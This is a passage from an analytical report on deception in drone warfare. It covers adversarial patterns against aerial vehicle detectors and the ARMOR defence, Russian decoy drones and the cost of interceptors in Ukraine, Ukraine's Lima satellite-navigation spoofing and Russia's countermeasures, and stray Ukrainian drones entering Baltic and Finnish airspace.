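Some clustering is almost certain. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a pattern that fools the software in one will probably fool it in the next. Shrestha and colleagues do not treat repeated views of one parked vehicle as independent, for the same reason. In their physical test, the decal barely changed the detector's confidence from six of the seven camera positions and lowered it by 0.15 from the seventh.

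The table compares RAND's assumption with a simple alternative in which the view changes enough to give the detector a new chance only once a second. It also includes a pattern that works 70% of the time, close to the results on the 1:18 model.

| | New chance every frame | New chance every second |
|---|---|---|
| 99% pattern: average time between sightings | 3.3 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 99% pattern: chance of a sighting within 10 seconds | 95% | 10% |
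| 70% pattern: average time between sightings | 0.1 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 70% pattern: chance of a sighting within 10 seconds | nearly 100% | 97% |

One second is only an illustration, because the real interval depends on how the camera and the vehicle move. The reassurance in RAND's example depends heavily on errors being independent when the pattern is nearly perfect, but much less at the success rates researchers have measured. If a pattern works 70% of the time, the detector would probably spot the vehicle within a few seconds, even with only one new chance per second.

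Clustering has one advantage for the user, because thirty detections in a row are much harder to dismiss than a lone detection in 100 frames. A detector that falsely reports vehicles in 1% of frames would produce just as many lone detections. The user can also break up a long run of failures by circling or zooming. Zhang and colleagues suggest analysing each frame at several magnifications, because a pattern that works at one scale is very unlikely to work at all of them. This takes computing power that a small drone may not have.

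A surveillance drone can watch a road for minutes, whereas an attack drone that chooses its own target may have only seconds. The attack drone also has to come within the range where printed patterns have worked. If it has already locked on from farther away, its camera may resolve the pattern too late for it to protect the vehicle.

### Teaching a detector to ignore the pattern

The user can also change the detector. In *ARMOR: Manifold-Oriented Training for Adversarially Robust Aerial Object Detection under Data Scarcity* (separate from the radar project called ARMOR), Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this with fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures. They blacked out the background in the training pictures so that the model had to learn from the vehicles. They also covered part of each vehicle with random coloured dots to prepare the model for odd patterns there. They mixed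 in ordinary pictures because a model trained only on blacked-out ones detected many vehicles that did not exist.

They tested the resulting detector on the street that Du and colleagues had used, with a printed pattern on real cars. The original detector's average confidence fell to 0.01. A detector retrained in the ordinary way on pictures of the street averaged 0.38, still below the usual threshold of 0.5, while the ARMOR detector averaged 0.75. On cars without a pattern, the ARMOR detector averaged 0.92, slightly below the ordinarily retrained detector's 0.96.

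The deceiver in the printed test knew the original detector but not the defence. The researchers also tested a harder case on a computer, using patterns designed specifically against ARMOR. Its confidence fell to 0.62 under the main attack and to 0.48, just below the threshold, under the strongest variation. The other defences tested scored between 0.14 and 0.30 under the main attack. A deceiver who obtains the hardened model can therefore still do damage, though much less than before.

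A detector can still pick out a vehicle to which it gives a low score. Under an attack designed against it, the ordinarily retrained detector gave cars an average confidence of 0.14, but its average precision, which measures how well it ranks real cars above everything else, was 0.95 out of 1. On that street, the user could have found most of the cars by lowering the confidence threshold. On a battlefield full of wrecks and debris, that lower threshold would probably produce many more false alarms.

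The researchers tested fast movement with palm-sized toy cars driven by pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous. On blurred cars without a printed pattern, ARMOR scored 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinarily retrained detector. When the blurred cars had a pattern, ARMOR scored 0.59 and the other detector 0.23. A user who expects few patterns and many speeding vehicles might do better without ARMOR.

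ARMOR also worked on a five-megabyte detector, small enough for a drone. Against a pattern made for the older YOLOv3, the hardened small model's confidence stayed at 0.68. With ordinary retraining, its confidence fell from 0.66 to 0.55, which still counts as a detection. Without training on pictures from the site, the small model scored only 0.12 even on cars with no pattern. Changing detectors can make a pattern less effective, but the new detector is of little use until someone has trained it for the place where it will fly.

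### Who gains at present

On this evidence, the user has the advantage, provided it can film from well above 100 feet, watch for more than a few seconds and retrain its detector. The user chooses the view after the deceiver has committed to a pattern. Retraining is also fairly easy. ARMOR needed only a few hundred labelled pictures, which a user can collect on its own flights, whereas a deceiver who wants to design against the new model first has to obtain it. The deceiver may do better with ordinary camouflage or cheap decoys.

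The advantage does not extend to every army. An army that sends low-flying drones with a downloaded detector and a single camera is operating close to the conditions in which patterns have worked best. Its opponent can download the same detector, as Du and colleagues point out, and practise on it. If the opponent's drones search from higher up with models trained on its own pictures, printed patterns could hide vehicles from the first army's drones but do almost nothing against the opponent's.

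Printed patterns may not work at all against some drones. All these tests used ordinary cameras, while the Geran-2 that came down over Sumy carried an infrared camera, which records heat. A pattern that works through its colours may be invisible to such a camera. If so, a side that can afford infrared cameras on every drone would have little to fear from printed patterns.

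## Decoy drones and air defence in Ukraine

Printed patterns have barely been used outside tests, but Russian air attacks on Ukraine have relied on decoys since 2024. In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 long-range drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The two main decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, are much cheaper than an armed Shahed or Geran but look similar enough on radar for air-defence crews to treat them as a threat.

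In these attacks Russia is the deceiver and Ukraine is the user, because Ukraine's radars, missiles and interceptor drones have to deal with whatever appears. These defences are only partly autonomous, so the evidence mostly concerns people and machines working together.

Decoys are most useful in salvos, the large coordinated barrages that CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* distinguishes from routine daily attacks. Salvos make up about a tenth of Russia's air operations and are meant partly to overwhelm Ukraine's defences and exhaust their resources. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* in late 2024 said that decoys also scatter Ukraine's air defences and help Russia locate its radars, missile launchers and gun crews.

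### How many of the drones are decoys

The share of decoys has fallen since early 2025. The Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put it at half in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and at 40% by October (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). On one night in July, however, only about 300 of 728 drones were Shaheds, according to UNN's *Enemy increases number of decoy drones in night attacks on Ukraine*, which would make nearly 60% of the drones decoys.

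Anokhin's December figures also give 40%, while the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that monitors the air war, puts that month's share at 38%. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35–40% for large attacks. All these estimates rely on Ukrainian officials, who can examine wreckage and recordings after an attack, but recognising a decoy in flight is much harder.

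The decoys also make Ukraine's published interception rates hard to interpret. The foundation reports that Ukraine stopped 81% of the drones in December and that 987 got through. Ukraine's interception rate for armed drones was therefore between 68%, if all 987 were armed, and 100%, if all were decoys. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough that Ukraine could report a high overall rate for a night when many of the armed drones got through.

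### What a decoy costs the defender

Suppose Ukraine cannot tell decoys from armed drones, fires one interceptor at each and never misses. Against 100 drones, 40 of them decoys, it uses 100 interceptors to stop 60 armed drones, or 1.67 for each. If decoys make up a share *d* of the salvo, Ukraine needs 1/(1 − *d*) interceptors per armed drone. With 50% decoys it needs two, so the fall from 50% to 40% saved it one interceptor in six. On the July night it would have needed about 2.4. If each drone took two shots to bring down, the number of interceptors per armed drone would double in every case.

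Whether Ukraine can afford to shoot down decoys depends on the interceptor. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts the price of Russia's decoys below $10,000, and Frontliner puts the price of one model, the Gerbera, at $2,000–3,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to Maurin, while Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500.

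The cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends on a move divided by what the other spends to answer it. In the table, a ratio below 1 means Russia spends less on the decoy than Ukraine spends on stopping it. The missile is priced at $500,000, towards the lower end of Maurin's range.

| Ukraine's answer to one decoy | Ratio for a $10,000 decoy | Ratio for a $2,500 decoy |
|---|---|---|
| One missile | 0.02 | 0.005 |
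| One interceptor drone | 4 | 1 |
| Three interceptor drones | 1.33 | 0.33 |

When Ukraine fires a missile at a $10,000 decoy, Russia spends two cents for every dollar Ukraine spends, compared with four dollars when Ukraine stops the decoy with an interceptor drone. Using the drone gives Ukraine the financial advantage, even though Ukraine is no better at recognising the decoy.

The cost advantage can also return to Russia. If Frontliner's price is right, the two sides spend about the same when the first interceptor hits, and Russia spends less when Ukraine needs several. Ukraine also has to pay for radars, crews and launch sites, which the $2,500 does not cover.

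Interceptor missiles are expensive, and a defender cannot replace them quickly because they take months to build. In April 2026, Ukraine intercepted only 17% of Russia's ballistic missiles, down from an average of 37% in the first quarter. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) thinks shortages of Patriot and other interceptors were the likely cause. It does not blame decoys for the shortage, but when interceptors are this scarce, firing one at an unarmed decoy could leave a city unprotected against a far more destructive weapon.

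### Ukraine's cheap interceptors

Ukraine used to bring down many low-flying drones with machine guns, which are cheaper still. Russia then flew its drones higher, beyond the reach of gunfire, and sent Gerberas along with them. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, 2025), these changes forced Ukraine to use up costly air defences.

Interceptor drones gave Ukraine a cheap defence at those heights. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes a network of radars, microphones, cameras and infrared sensors that tracked incoming drones. An operator launched an interceptor towards one, and the interceptor's camera and onboard computer guided it through the last stretch. Operators needed less skill, and interceptions became much more effective.

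By February 2026, interceptor drones were responsible for about a third of the drones that Ukraine brought down, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports, citing Ukrainian sources, that they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. The overall interception rate rose from 81% in December to 91.5% in May, according to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026), though other defences also contributed to this improvement.

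### Why better sorting may not save much

Ukraine could also try to identify the decoys and not fire at them. Its network of different sensors should help, but public accounts mostly describe how the network finds and tracks drones, and give no success rate for telling armed drones from decoys. Frontliner reports that Ukraine's air defences cannot tell them apart.

The benefit of sorting decoys from armed drones depends on the price of the interceptor. Suppose a salvo of 500 drones includes 200 decoys, and software dismisses half the decoys but also 5% of the armed drones. Ukraine saves 115 shots but lets 15 armed drones through. If the shots are $500,000 missiles, it saves $57.5 million. If they are $2,500 interceptor drones, it saves $287,500, which is less than $20,000 for each armed drone it lets through, and a single hit on a power station could cost far more.

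With enough cheap interceptors, it therefore makes sense to shoot at everything. Sorting decoys from armed drones is more valuable when interceptors are scarce, because it lets crews deal with the most likely threats first. It would also be more valuable to a defender that had only missiles.

A crew that correctly identifies a Gerbera can no longer safely ignore it, because the type alone does not show whether the drone is dangerous. Ihnat warned in October 2025 that decoys, including the Gerbera, could carry explosives. *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Ukrainian specialists found the wreckage of a Gerbera that had apparently carried a smaller video-guided drone. They did not find the smaller drone, which could have been for attack or reconnaissance. Russia may simply have wanted another use for a cheap airframe.

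### Russia turns to speed

Russia's main answer to the interceptors was a faster drone. The Geran-2 flies at 150–180 kilometres an hour, and the first jet-powered version, which Russia's military received in early 2025, flies at 300–350. Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues, who blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8% over the same two months. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, attributes the drop mainly to the faster drones and calculates that it led to 160 more hits on infrastructure.

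Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, writes that the speed of jet drones threatened the cheap layer of Ukraine's defences, which keeps the rest affordable. But using jet drones also lost Russia some of its price advantage. Meduza cites estimates that they cost several times as much as the old drones, which Black, citing CSIS, prices at $35,000 each. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

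Ukraine was shooting down 55% of jet Shaheds by late September. Two months later, its General Staff reported shooting down 77% of them in a single week, and 91% of all other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The two figures for jets may not cover comparable attacks, and both come from Ukraine. If they are roughly right, Ukraine reversed much of the earlier fall in its interception rate within months, although 255 jets still got past its defences that week.

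A Gerbera that resembles a Geran-2 cannot pass for a jet-powered drone, which flies two or three times as fast. It can still draw interceptors away from the slower armed drones and keep crews busy. Russia was still using both types of decoy on 1 November 2026, when it launched 433 drones, 64 of them jets, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026).

Decoys probably form a smaller share of some attacks than they used to. Vivdych's figures for the week in late November imply about 1,100 jets and 800 slower drones. Decoys could have made up 40% of them only if almost every slow drone was a decoy. The mix also varies from night to night. In the attack that Vivdych reported on 2 December, 52 of the 77 drones were jets (*Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, 2026).

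### Ukraine's own decoys

Ukraine can also use decoys against Russia. Maurin reports that the Ukrainian company OM Defence System makes a long-range decoy called the Spectr to exhaust Russian air defences. There seem to be no public figures on how many decoys Ukraine launches or what share of its attacks they make up, so we cannot do the interceptor calculation for Russia.

Russia is clearly exposed to this kind of pressure. Ukrainian drones have reached refineries about 2,500 kilometres behind the front, so Russia has an enormous area to defend. In his June monitor, Welsch reports that Russia increasingly has to use modern, expensive interceptors against large numbers of Ukrainian strikes, and that there are signs its stocks of the S-300, an older long-range air-defence missile, are falling. Most of that pressure may come from armed drones, but a decoy that draws an expensive missile would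 be as cost-effective for Ukraine as the Gerbera has been for Russia.

Both countries can therefore exploit the weakness, but their exposure differs. Ukraine has faced thousands of drones a month and has built a cheap defence against the slower ones. Russia has to spread its defences over far more territory, and cheap interceptors can't protect refineries outside their range.

*Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is also becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles and aircraft in the US Army's new concept of operations. The concept is a plan for future fighting and provides no evidence of how well such deception works.

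### Draining a defence and fooling its software

Decoys can deplete Ukraine's air defences even though commanders know that many of the approaching drones are decoys, because as long as they don't know which ones, they have to shoot at them all. Fooling an automated classifier, the software that labels an object as a threat or as harmless, is different because it requires the software to give the wrong label.

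The war in Ukraine provides good evidence that decoy drones drain air defences, but very little that they fool classifiers. Maurin argues that armies should try to deceive the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets, as well as the enemy commander. He calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

Maurin's own example involved deceiving people. In January 2025, he radioed a false call for help from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, pretending to be in a trench. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench. Maurin has since founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. His admission about classifiers is more credible because a bolder claim would have served his commercial interest better.

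Draining a user's interceptors and fooling its classifier require different responses. Cheap interceptors let the user afford to fire at decoys, but they don't correct the classifier's mistakes. Retraining the classifier may correct them, but it saves interceptors only if commanders trust the software enough to hold their fire.

### The advantage of a first appearance

Maurin hypothesises that a decoy works best the first time defenders encounter it. A classifier that has not been trained on a particular decoy has to compare it with the objects it was trained on, and will probably label a good imitation of a Shahed as a real one. Once defenders have confirmed examples, they can train the software to recognise the fake. Maurin also hypothesises that even a decoy the software rejects may take up computing capacity or an analyst's attention.

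If the decoy and the real drone look the same on radar, the user also needs a camera, microphone or other sensor that can tell them apart. The deceiver can change the decoy, but each change costs money and the new version will be unfamiliar for only a limited time.

Unlike a one-way attack drone, a radar station usually survives and keeps its recordings, and the decoys it tracked come down on territory its own side controls. The two sides are in similar positions here, since Ukraine can study fallen Gerberas and Russia can study fallen Spectrs. New decoys should not fool either side for long if it collects the wreckage and updates its software.

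### Poland, the Gulf and Iran

In September 2025, Russian drones entered the airspace of Poland, a country outside the war whose defence lacked enough cheap interceptors. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three drones, which were probably of the Gerbera type, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. DW put the price of drones like those used in Ukraine at €10,000–30,000 and described jets and air-to-air missiles as far from a cost-effective answer to them. No one was hurt, but debris, probably from a NATO missile, damaged a house near Lublin.

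Ukraine's cheaper defence, the interceptor drone, has since spread to the Gulf, where Ukrainian interceptors have brought down Iranian drones during the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia fired record number of drones at Ukraine in April* (2026). A country with the right ally can therefore adopt a defence that another army spent years developing.

There seems to be no public count of decoys in the Iran war comparable to Ukraine's. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation links Ukraine's shortage of Patriot missiles to their heavy use in that war, but it is not publicly known how many of those missiles, if any, were fired at decoys.

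## Ukraine's spoofing of Russian drones and missiles

Shooting at every approaching drone, decoy or not, works only while the defender has enough interceptors. Ukraine also defends itself without interceptors, by deceiving the weapons Russia uses. It transmits false satellite-navigation signals so that the weapons lose track of their position and miss.

### Why a false position sends a drone astray

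A drone on a programmed route repeatedly compares its position with the route and steers to close any gap. If its receiver accepts a false signal that puts it three kilometres east of where it is, the drone turns west until the reported position matches the route, which leaves it flying three kilometres west of the route.

Lima, Ukraine's best-known spoofing system, often gives drones a position in Peru, more than 12,000 kilometres away, which is probably too implausible to steer them anywhere in particular. As with jamming, the drone has to fall back on its inertial unit, which drifts by about two kilometres for every 100 kilometres of flight, according to Melkozerova (2026), in *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles*. At that rate, a weapon that loses satellite navigation 10 kilometres from its target misses by about 200 metres. That may save a power transformer, but in a city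 it may only move the explosion to the next street.

### From Pokrova to Lima

Pokrova was the first of these systems to become publicly known, and Valerii Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former top general, was the first to mention it. Vakulina's *Lost and spoofed*, from late 2024, explains that the name refers to the veil that the Virgin Mary is said to have cast over Constantinople in the 10th century. Few other details are public.

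Much more is known about Lima, because its maker, the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems, talks to journalists. Lima grew out of Night Watch, a group of volunteers who had been using reflectors to mislead cruise missiles. When two missiles flew at the same target and the reflectors diverted only one, the volunteers realised the missiles were probably also using satellite navigation. They knew nothing about it, so they tracked down engineers from Ukraine's Soviet-era arms factories who had developed guidance systems for Russian missiles, according to Trench Art's *To Beat Missiles, Ukraine Tracked Old Soviet Engineers*. A country without such engineers would have had to learn the same things from captured weapons or spies.

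An early task was protecting Reni, a Danube port that Ukraine uses as a backup to Odesa. The first installation had problems, and the team also had to prove that it was defending the port. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Built a Jammer That Tells Russian Drones They're In Peru* explains that the false position in Peru served as a signature as well as a joke about the system's name. The Ukrainian military began using Lima in July 2024 and extended it to civilian infrastructure in October 2025. By May 2026, Cascade had supplied more than 400 stations.

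### What "lost" means

Ukraine reports a drone as "lost" if it was not shot down and did not reach its target. The most widely quoted figures come from two nights in 2024.

| Night | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 105 | 78 (74%) | 23 (22%) | 4 |
| 1–2 December | 110 | 52 (47%) | 50 (45%) | 8 |

Some reports treat these percentages as monthly averages. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Uses Electronic Warfare to Force Shahed Drones to Deviate*, for example, compares the 45% with "22% in October". The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that the number of lost drones rose significantly between October and November, and credits Ukrainian electronic warfare. The trend is probably real, but two nights are too few to measure it.

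Ukraine stopped 96% of the drones on the first night and 93% on the second, if lost drones count as stopped. If electronic warfare caused the increase in lost drones, its main benefit was that Ukraine had fewer drones to shoot down.

A drone can be lost without being spoofed. Jamming may make it drift, its engine may fail, or it may be a decoy that flies until its fuel runs out. If half of the 110 drones in December were decoys, as the Ukrainian Air Force estimated was the case two months later, those 55 decoys could account for all 50 losses. That is unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out.

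Without a crash site, "lost" mostly means that nobody knows what happened to the weapon, but investigators can sometimes establish the cause from the wreckage. On 28 March 2026 the Air Force recorded a Kinzhal, an air-launched hypersonic missile, as "locationally lost". The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026) reports that Night Watch later found the crash site in an empty field and attributed the miss to Lima.

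The flights into Belarus are better evidence of diversion. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, counted nine drones entering Belarus in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. All but three of the November drones were Shaheds, so decoys cannot explain the increase. Belarus, Russia's ally, scrambled jets when 38 drones arrived over two days, which suggests Russia had not warned it. Russia may still have routed some drones through Belarus to avoid Ukrainian defences. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Vakulina that spoofing gradually bends a drone's course, which may be why many ended up in Belarus instead of turning back to Russia.

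Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones that month, according to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, so about 6% of them entered Belarus. The true share may be higher, since the Hajun Project believes that some crashes have gone unreported. Belarusian authorities detained a homeowner in the town of Kalinkavichy after a camera filmed a drone crashing there.

### Lima's claimed results

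Cascade says Lima jammed 20,500 Shaheds and misdirected dozens of missiles in the 18 months to May 2026. "Jammed" presumably means Lima disrupted a drone's navigation. The figure does not show how many of those drones missed their targets, or how many air defences then shot down.

Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026) reports that the company also claims Lima diverted 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026, but notes that no international media have verified its results. If Russia had kept launching drones at its December 2025 rate, it would have sent about 15,400 in those three months, and Lima would have diverted 65% of them. If Russia had launched 50% more, the share would be 43%. Interceptor drones, guns and missiles also brought down many drones, so some drones were probably counted more than once.

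NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders say Lima suppresses 70–95% of the drones within its range. In early autumn 2026, military experts estimated that electronic warfare was diverting about 40% of the drones launched at Kyiv, according to El Imparcial's *Así es la guerra radioeléctrica que Ucrania está usando contra Rusia*. Both figures could be right if many drones lose their satellite signal but still reach the city.

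Each station costs up to €58,000, or $68,000 according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*. Cascade estimates that a major city needs 30 to 100 of them, which would cost €1.7 million to €5.8 million. One interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about €5 million.

At the full price, 400 stations cost $27.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 20,500 drones, roughly half the price of a Sting interceptor. If only one in ten claimed successes was real, the cost per drone would rise to about $13,000, still well below the $35,000 price of a propeller-driven Shahed. These figures exclude crews, electricity and development, but Lima would still be a cheap defence even if its maker had greatly exaggerated the results.

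The claims about missiles are more striking and rest on fewer cases. Night Watch's commander, who uses the call sign Alchemist, says only one of 59 Kinzhals got past Lima. Maksym Skoretskyy, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, confirmed the figure to the Kyiv Independent, but he is part of the same military effort. Night Watch soldiers also say Lima sent two ballistic missiles into the Dnipro river, but El Imparcial states that electronic warfare cannot stop ballistic missiles.

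The disagreement may be partly about what counts as stopping a missile. Alchemist says Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles used to land within 10 metres of their targets and now miss by between 100 metres and more than a kilometre. If so, Lima can protect a targeted building but not the city around it.

### Better antennas and better transmitters

Russia's main protection against spoofing is an antenna made up of several smaller ones, called elements. A processor can identify and block interference by comparing what each element receives. Each additional element lets the antenna block one more source of interference, according to Militarnyi's *32-Element CRPA Antenna, Likely Manufactured in Alabuga, Was Found* (2026).

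In early 2025 Russia introduced improved versions of its Kometa antenna that made the existing Lima stations ineffective. Cascade's engineers took three months to develop a countermeasure, Lima Quant. Chinese developers also sold Russia mathematical models that made such antennas harder to overwhelm, but Alchemist says his team has defeated those too.

In September 2026, Mukhina reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026) that Russian drones would probably carry 20-element antennas within the month. By 9 October, some Shaheds had antennas with 32 elements, twice as many as before, according to Ukrinform's *Росіяни на антенах «Шахедів» вдвічі збільшили кількість елементів* (2026). The new antenna combines two 16-element antennas, each for a different frequency band, so it does not block twice as many transmitters on either band. There seem to be no public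 figures on how well it resists the current version of Lima.

Ukraine learned about the antenna from a drone it had shot down. The design resembled a product of the Chinese company Harxon, but rough metalwork and a factory stamp suggested that Russia had begun assembling its own. Night Watch and Cascade also use wreckage to update Lima. Russia can see which drones fail to arrive, but it cannot examine the equipment that diverted them unless it captures a station.

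Russia has also mounted jammers on some Shaheds. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) that they are meant to disrupt the interceptor drones that chase the Shaheds. They do not protect the Shaheds' own navigation. An American analyst described the early results as mixed. Even so, the jammers show that Ukraine's interceptors are also vulnerable to radio interference, and that an incoming drone can cause it.

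### Kyiv in autumn 2026

When spoofing began to divert many of the drones launched at Kyiv, Russia switched to steering them by radio, which does not depend on the satellite receiver. In October it used this method to hit bridges and warehouses.

Ukraine responded with a second defensive "dome", this time to jam the drones' radio links. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the authorities equipped hundreds of sites across Kyiv in a few weeks. Serhii Beskrestnov, Zelensky's adviser on defence technology, said that drones without a link circled over the city searching for a signal, which gave air defences more time to shoot them down. He also said that Russia had to pause and modify its drones.

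The pause was short. On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that drones also struck near the National Opera in the historic centre. Beskrestnov said that Russia was now using the drones' autonomous guidance and that they were hitting Kyiv essentially "anywhere". Attacks on the capital that week killed at least 32 people.

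It is unclear how much these drones decide for themselves. Beskrestnov says each starts from its last good satellite position and uses its sensors to head for somewhere such as the city centre. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst, says Russia has programmed the drones to strike several kilometres from where they lose the connection. A drone that recognises and chooses a building would be a fully autonomous weapon, whereas one that flies a set distance and dives would not. In either case, Ukraine's jamming had cut off the operator who would otherwise have chosen the target.

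This response did not restore the drones' accuracy. Kovalenko thinks Russia decided to accept missed targets as long as the drones came down on a market, a theatre or a housing block and caused damage and panic. Better spoofing cannot stop such attacks, because they no longer depend on hitting a particular place. Ukraine has to shoot the drones down, and Beskrestnov notes that it makes its own electronic warfare equipment but imports the missiles that are effective against drones.

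Russia is also trying to regain precision. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some drones can match their surroundings to stored images of the terrain, although Beskrestnov describes one such system as very inaccurate so far. Russia is also building a satellite internet network, Rassvet, that could give operators a new link to their drones. It has about 46 working satellites and needs 220–250 for full coverage. *Ukraine has months before Russian drones get satellite navigation* (NV, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov expects the network to be able to support precise drone strikes in six months to a year. Ukraine therefore has some time to prepare, which it did not have when Russia changed its drones' programming.

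### What the defence costs Ukrainians

A diverted drone or missile still crashes somewhere, usually with its warhead intact. Skoretskyy told Melkozerova that this can do more damage than the debris from one that air defences shoot down. Alchemist says that a wide enough protected zone can send missiles into open fields, but Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare can neither bring down a Shahed nor direct it to a chosen area. These two claims concern different weapons, but Beskrestnov's gives reason to doubt that Ukraine controls where most diverted drones land.

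The net benefit of spoofing is uncertain because there is no public data comparing the deaths caused by diverted weapons with those that accurate strikes would have caused. The benefit is probably large where targets are in open country and smaller where housing surrounds them.

False signals also reach civilian receivers. During air-raid alerts, phones in Kyiv often show their owners in Peru. Taxi apps have plotted routes across Europe and South America for trips within the city, and some residents have gone back to paper maps, Il Post reports. A Cascade driver leading New York Times reporters to the antennas had to pull over because his navigation had failed. Phone clocks can also go wrong, and in 2024 Ukraine's General Staff advised people to turn off automatic time updates.

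To limit the disruption, Ukraine does not transmit around the clock, according to RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026), a commentary by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. But in recent months some alerts have lasted most of the day. Russia can therefore disrupt daily life in Kyiv by keeping drones in the air, even if they hit nothing.

### The advantage of defending a fixed place

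A side defending a city knows what the enemy has to approach. It can put transmitters nearby, connect them to the electricity grid and replace them when a better version is ready. An incoming weapon has to carry its own protection, within limits of weight, power and cost, and a one-way drone destroys that protection on its only flight. In December 2025 alone, Russia launched more than seven strike drones for each Lima station that Cascade had supplied by the following May, and every one of those drones would have needed its own better antenna.

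The advantage is smaller outside the cities. Russia uses glide bombs mostly near the front, where Ukraine controls only part of the ground it would need for transmitters, so Ukraine took longer to find a way to divert them. Alchemist estimates that covering the whole country would cost $1 billion, plus $800 million for defence against ballistic missiles.

Russia can also send its drones around a station once it has located the interference. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes an electronic warfare unit's maps, on which Russian drones began avoiding its position near the Belarusian border after it installed a new system. The detour uses fuel and shortens the drones' reach, but it may also take them over less protected places. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Laichter and Moroziuk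 that "any advantage you get is temporary".

Russia has the same advantage when it defends its own refineries, ports and air bases, and its spoofing from Kaliningrad reaches well beyond its borders. But a miss matters more to Ukraine than to Russia. A Ukrainian drone that lands two kilometres from a refinery has failed. If Kovalenko is right that Russia is content to hit almost anything in Kyiv, a Russian drone that misses its target there by the same distance can still serve Russia's purpose.

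## Russia's diversion of Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace

When Ukraine attacks targets in Russia, Ukraine is the user and Russia is the deceiver. Ukraine's long-range drones also navigate by satellite, and Russia jams and spoofs them to protect its refineries and ports. In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports, including Ust-Luga and Primorsk. Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* describes how the drones flew along the borders of Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Finland to reach them. Dozens have strayed into the airspace of these four countries, which are all NATO members that support Ukraine.

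### The incursions of 2026

On 23 March a drone crashed in Lithuania, whose radars had not detected it. Two days later another crashed in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in north-eastern Estonia without disrupting the electricity supply. According to Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, the drones had probably strayed during attacks on Primorsk and Ust-Luga. On 29 March drones entered south-eastern Finland. European Pravda's *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia* (2026) reports that at least one was Ukrainian and that Ukraine's Foreign Ministry apologised.

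On 7 May three Ukrainian drones entered Latvia. Two hit an empty oil depot near Rēzekne, in the east of the country, according to European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026). Ukraine acknowledged the drones were its own, apologised and offered help.

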